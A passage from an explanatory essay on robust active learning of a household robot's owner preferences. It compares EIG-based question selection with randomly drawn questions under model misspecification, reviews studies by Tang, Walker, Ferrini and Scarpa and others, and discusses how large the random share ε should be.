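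The second criterion, R-IDeA, multiplies this score by a term for de-amplification. This term is meant to select questions where the two errors add up, since correcting the estimate there should help most. The learner can't observe the misspecification error, so it trains a second model to fit the answers so far while disagreeing with the current one. It then favours questions on which the two models differ by more than a threshold, τ.

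The theoretical argument for this last step has a gap. Tang and colleagues state that if the current estimate differs enough from the best-fitting model, their errors must point the same way. Suppose the owner would wait 10 seconds, the best-fitting model predicts 7 and the robot's current estimate is 17. The difference of 10 is more than three times the best-fitting model's error of 3, which is enough for the theorem. Yet the errors point in opposite directions, because the theorem's condition restricts only the size of the difference, not its direction. If R-IDeA works, it may be because it asks about points on which two plausible models disagree.

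The experiments compared both criteria with plain EIG and with random questions on three simulated tasks, none of which involved preferences. In the first, the learner used ten questions to fit a straight line to a quadratic curve. In the second, it located two hidden sound sources from 30 measurements while assuming the wrong signal strength. In the third, it chose when to take ten blood samples to learn how the body absorbs and removes a drug, while assuming two absorption rates instead of one.

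In the main comparison on each task, R-IDeA had the lowest error. R-I also beat both plain EIG and random questions on the straight-line task. When the model was correct, all the methods reached similar errors on that task, so the robust criteria lost little accuracy there.

On the sound and drug tasks, R-IDeA's questions were less representative than those of any other method, including plain EIG. On the sound task, the errors of EIG and R-I rose slightly as they collected more measurements, although their questions became more representative. This supports the view that error depends on more than how well the questions match the target distribution.

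The results also depended on the settings. With λ at 0.25, R-IDeA did worse than random questions on the drug task, and both new criteria did worse than random on a straight-line task where the true relationship was more strongly curved. With λ at 1, R-IDeA did worse than random questions on the sound task. The best τ also varied between tasks, and Tang and colleagues don't yet have a method for choosing either setting in advance. A robot's designer would have to choose both without knowing how the owner really answers, so random questions are simpler to use.

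### Surveys built on a wrong guess

*D-efficient or deficient?* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a transport study, compared random and optimised questions in simulated surveys about the value of time. The simulated travellers chose between a faster and a cheaper way to make a trip. Most of the optimised surveys were designed assuming that an hour was worth $20. The researchers simulated answers for 15 true values between $0 and $100 an hour.

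An efficient survey designed on the assumption that travellers value their time at $20 an hour consists mostly of choices that would be nearly even at that value, such as whether to pay $10 to save half an hour. If their time is really worth $80 an hour, the half hour is worth $40 and almost all of them pay. The researcher then learns little from the answers except that $20 was too low.

The efficient survey gave the most precise estimates when the true value was between $10 and $30. It was the least precise below $5 and above $40, and it got much worse above $50. The random survey did not get much worse until about $80. Neither did a survey that allowed for large uncertainty about the $20 guess, but one that allowed for only small uncertainty got much worse above about $50. Walker and colleagues conclude that the random survey is arguably as good as any, and that researchers should use efficient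 surveys only when they have an excellent initial guess.

This is good evidence about the effects of a poor prior, but not of a wrong response model, because the simulated travellers followed the same logistic model that the researchers fitted. Only the assumed value of time was wrong. Walker and colleagues say that they studied efficiency, not bias or specification errors.

Their surveys were also fixed in advance, whereas a robot that picks each question by EIG would start offering higher prices after a few answers. Walker and colleagues did test a partial form of adaptation, using 50 or 200 of 1,000 answers to improve the guess before designing the rest of the survey. This helped when the true value was extreme, but for moderate values it did worse than a simple survey that made no guess.

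They also describe two studies that are closer to the problem of a wrong model. Fosgerau and Börjesson (2015) and Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues (2016) each estimated the value of time from parts of a survey that covered only a limited range of trade-offs between time and money, and found that the estimate depended on the range. Fosgerau and Börjesson attributed this to a model that ignored differences between people. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues used a more complex model and thought people's preferences really varied with the choices on offer. Under either explanation, a survey with a narrow range of questions would give misleading estimates for choices outside that range.

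Ferrini and Scarpa (2005) varied the response model in *Experimental Designs for Environmental Valuation with Choice-Experiments*. They simulated people choosing one of two programmes for improving a rural landscape or leaving it as it was. Three of their four surveys used prior information about the weights, to different degrees. The fourth, called the shifted design, used none. It paired each option in a balanced set with another in which every feature had moved to its next level. The shifted design is a useful comparison for an optimised survey, but its questions aren't random.

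In one test, the simulated people followed the ordinary logistic model, and the analysis used a more flexible model that allowed for attachment to the status quo. For the most valued feature, the survey with the most detailed prior information did best, with a mean squared error of 7.2 at 500 responses, compared with 15.7 for the shifted design. The flexible model includes the ordinary logistic model as a special case, so it was correct by the definition used earlier, though more complicated than necessary. Ferrini and Scarpa nevertheless describe it as misspecified.

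In the other test, people were attached to the status quo. The analysis allowed for it, but the optimised surveys had been designed for the ordinary logistic model. This time the shifted design was the most robust, and surveys that used more prior information led to more bias.

This result supports asking uninformed questions when the model behind the design is wrong. It only partly supports mixing random questions into a robot's session, because the robot would also use its wrong model to interpret the answers.

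### Random questions as a test of the model

Random questions can also test the robot's predictions, and this use requires fewer of them. Before the robot hears the answer to a random question, it can record the probability it gives to each option. Because the questions come from the target distribution, the average score of these predictions is an unbiased estimate of how well the robot predicts the choices it will face. The robot can still learn from each answer after scoring its prediction.

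Questions chosen by EIG can't provide this test on their own. In the x² example, when every question is at x = 1, the fitted model predicts the answers perfectly. On random questions, its average squared error would be about 0.043 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the model predicts an error of only 0.010. Ten random questions would usually be enough to detect the difference.

With two-way choices, each answer carries less information. In the clearance example, the robot predicts a 27% chance that the owner will accept a 7.5-second delay for 10 centimetres, when the real chance is 73%. If the robot were right, the chance of six or more acceptances in ten answers would be only about 3%. For this owner it is about 90%, so ten such answers are a fairly good test. But if ε is 0.2 and half of the random questions are about 10 centimetres, the robot has to ask about 100 questions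 to get those ten answers.

Few owners will answer that many, so it makes sense to pool results from many owners. If a robot predicts 80% of choices correctly, four random questions measure its accuracy with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is too imprecise to tell a good model from a bad one. Asking 100 owners four questions each reduces the standard error to 2 points.

Raw accuracy can mislead, because even a robot with the right model predicts badly before it has learned much. A better test is to compare the robot's accuracy with its confidence. If the model and the prior are right, predictions made with 90% confidence should be correct 90% of the time across many owners, even early in a session. If only 75% of them are correct, the model or the prior is wrong.

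The test doesn't show whether the error is in the noise level, the utility function or the prior. Asking some of the random questions twice would help distinguish noise from a missing feature, as with the flat-hunter. The robot can also fit its weights to the random answers alone and compare them with the weights from all its answers. In the x² example with 20 random questions out of 100, the two slopes would be about 0.75 and 0.98. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this gap is too large to be due to chance.

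Bach offers a way to also use the chosen questions in such a check. The method averages the loss over all the answers, with importance weights, and adds a correction for the variance of the estimate. This works only if every question in the target distribution has some chance of being asked, which the random draws guarantee. But when EIG picks a single question each time, the chosen answers again get almost no weight, so the estimate would depend mainly on the random ones.

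### What random questions cost

If the model is right, random questions slow the robot down. In the x² example, it needs about 15% more questions to reach the same precision when 20% are random, and 50% more when half are. If it learned nothing from random questions, it would need 25% and 100% more.

The efficiency of random preference questions depends on how many pairs have obvious answers. In simulations by Walker and colleagues, many questions in the random and balanced surveys included one option that was both cheaper and faster than the other. Removing those pairs from the balanced survey brought its precision close to that of the efficient surveys. A robot could also remove obvious pairs, but it should keep a few for testing because they reveal slips.

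The robot also needs its target distribution, which Sugiyama assumes is known or can be estimated from a large collection of examples without answers. A household robot could record the situations it meets while clearing the table and draw its random questions from them. If it drew random speeds and distances instead, many of the resulting situations would never occur in that home, and the 1/ε guarantee would apply to the wrong distribution.

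### How large should ε be?

The best share of random questions depends on the noise and the length of the session. In the x² example with 20 questions, an unweighted fit and noise with a standard deviation of 1, any share from 0 to 60% gives nearly the same error. The best share is about 90% if the standard deviation drops to 0.5, or if it stays at 1 but the session has 100 questions. A robot that expects a long session should therefore ask more random questions.

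None of the experiments described here varied ε. Tang and colleagues compared fully random questions with EIG and their own criteria. Sugiyama varied the spread of the questions but didn't mix two sources, and Walker and colleagues compared whole surveys. These studies therefore provide evidence about sessions with no random questions and sessions with only random questions, but they don't show whether making 10% or 30% of the questions random would be a good compromise.

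The calculations suggest that the share of random questions should depend on their purpose. One in every 10 or 20 may be enough to test a model across many users. A share that small does very little to protect the estimate for a single person without reweighting, and with reweighting the robot relies on only one or two answers.
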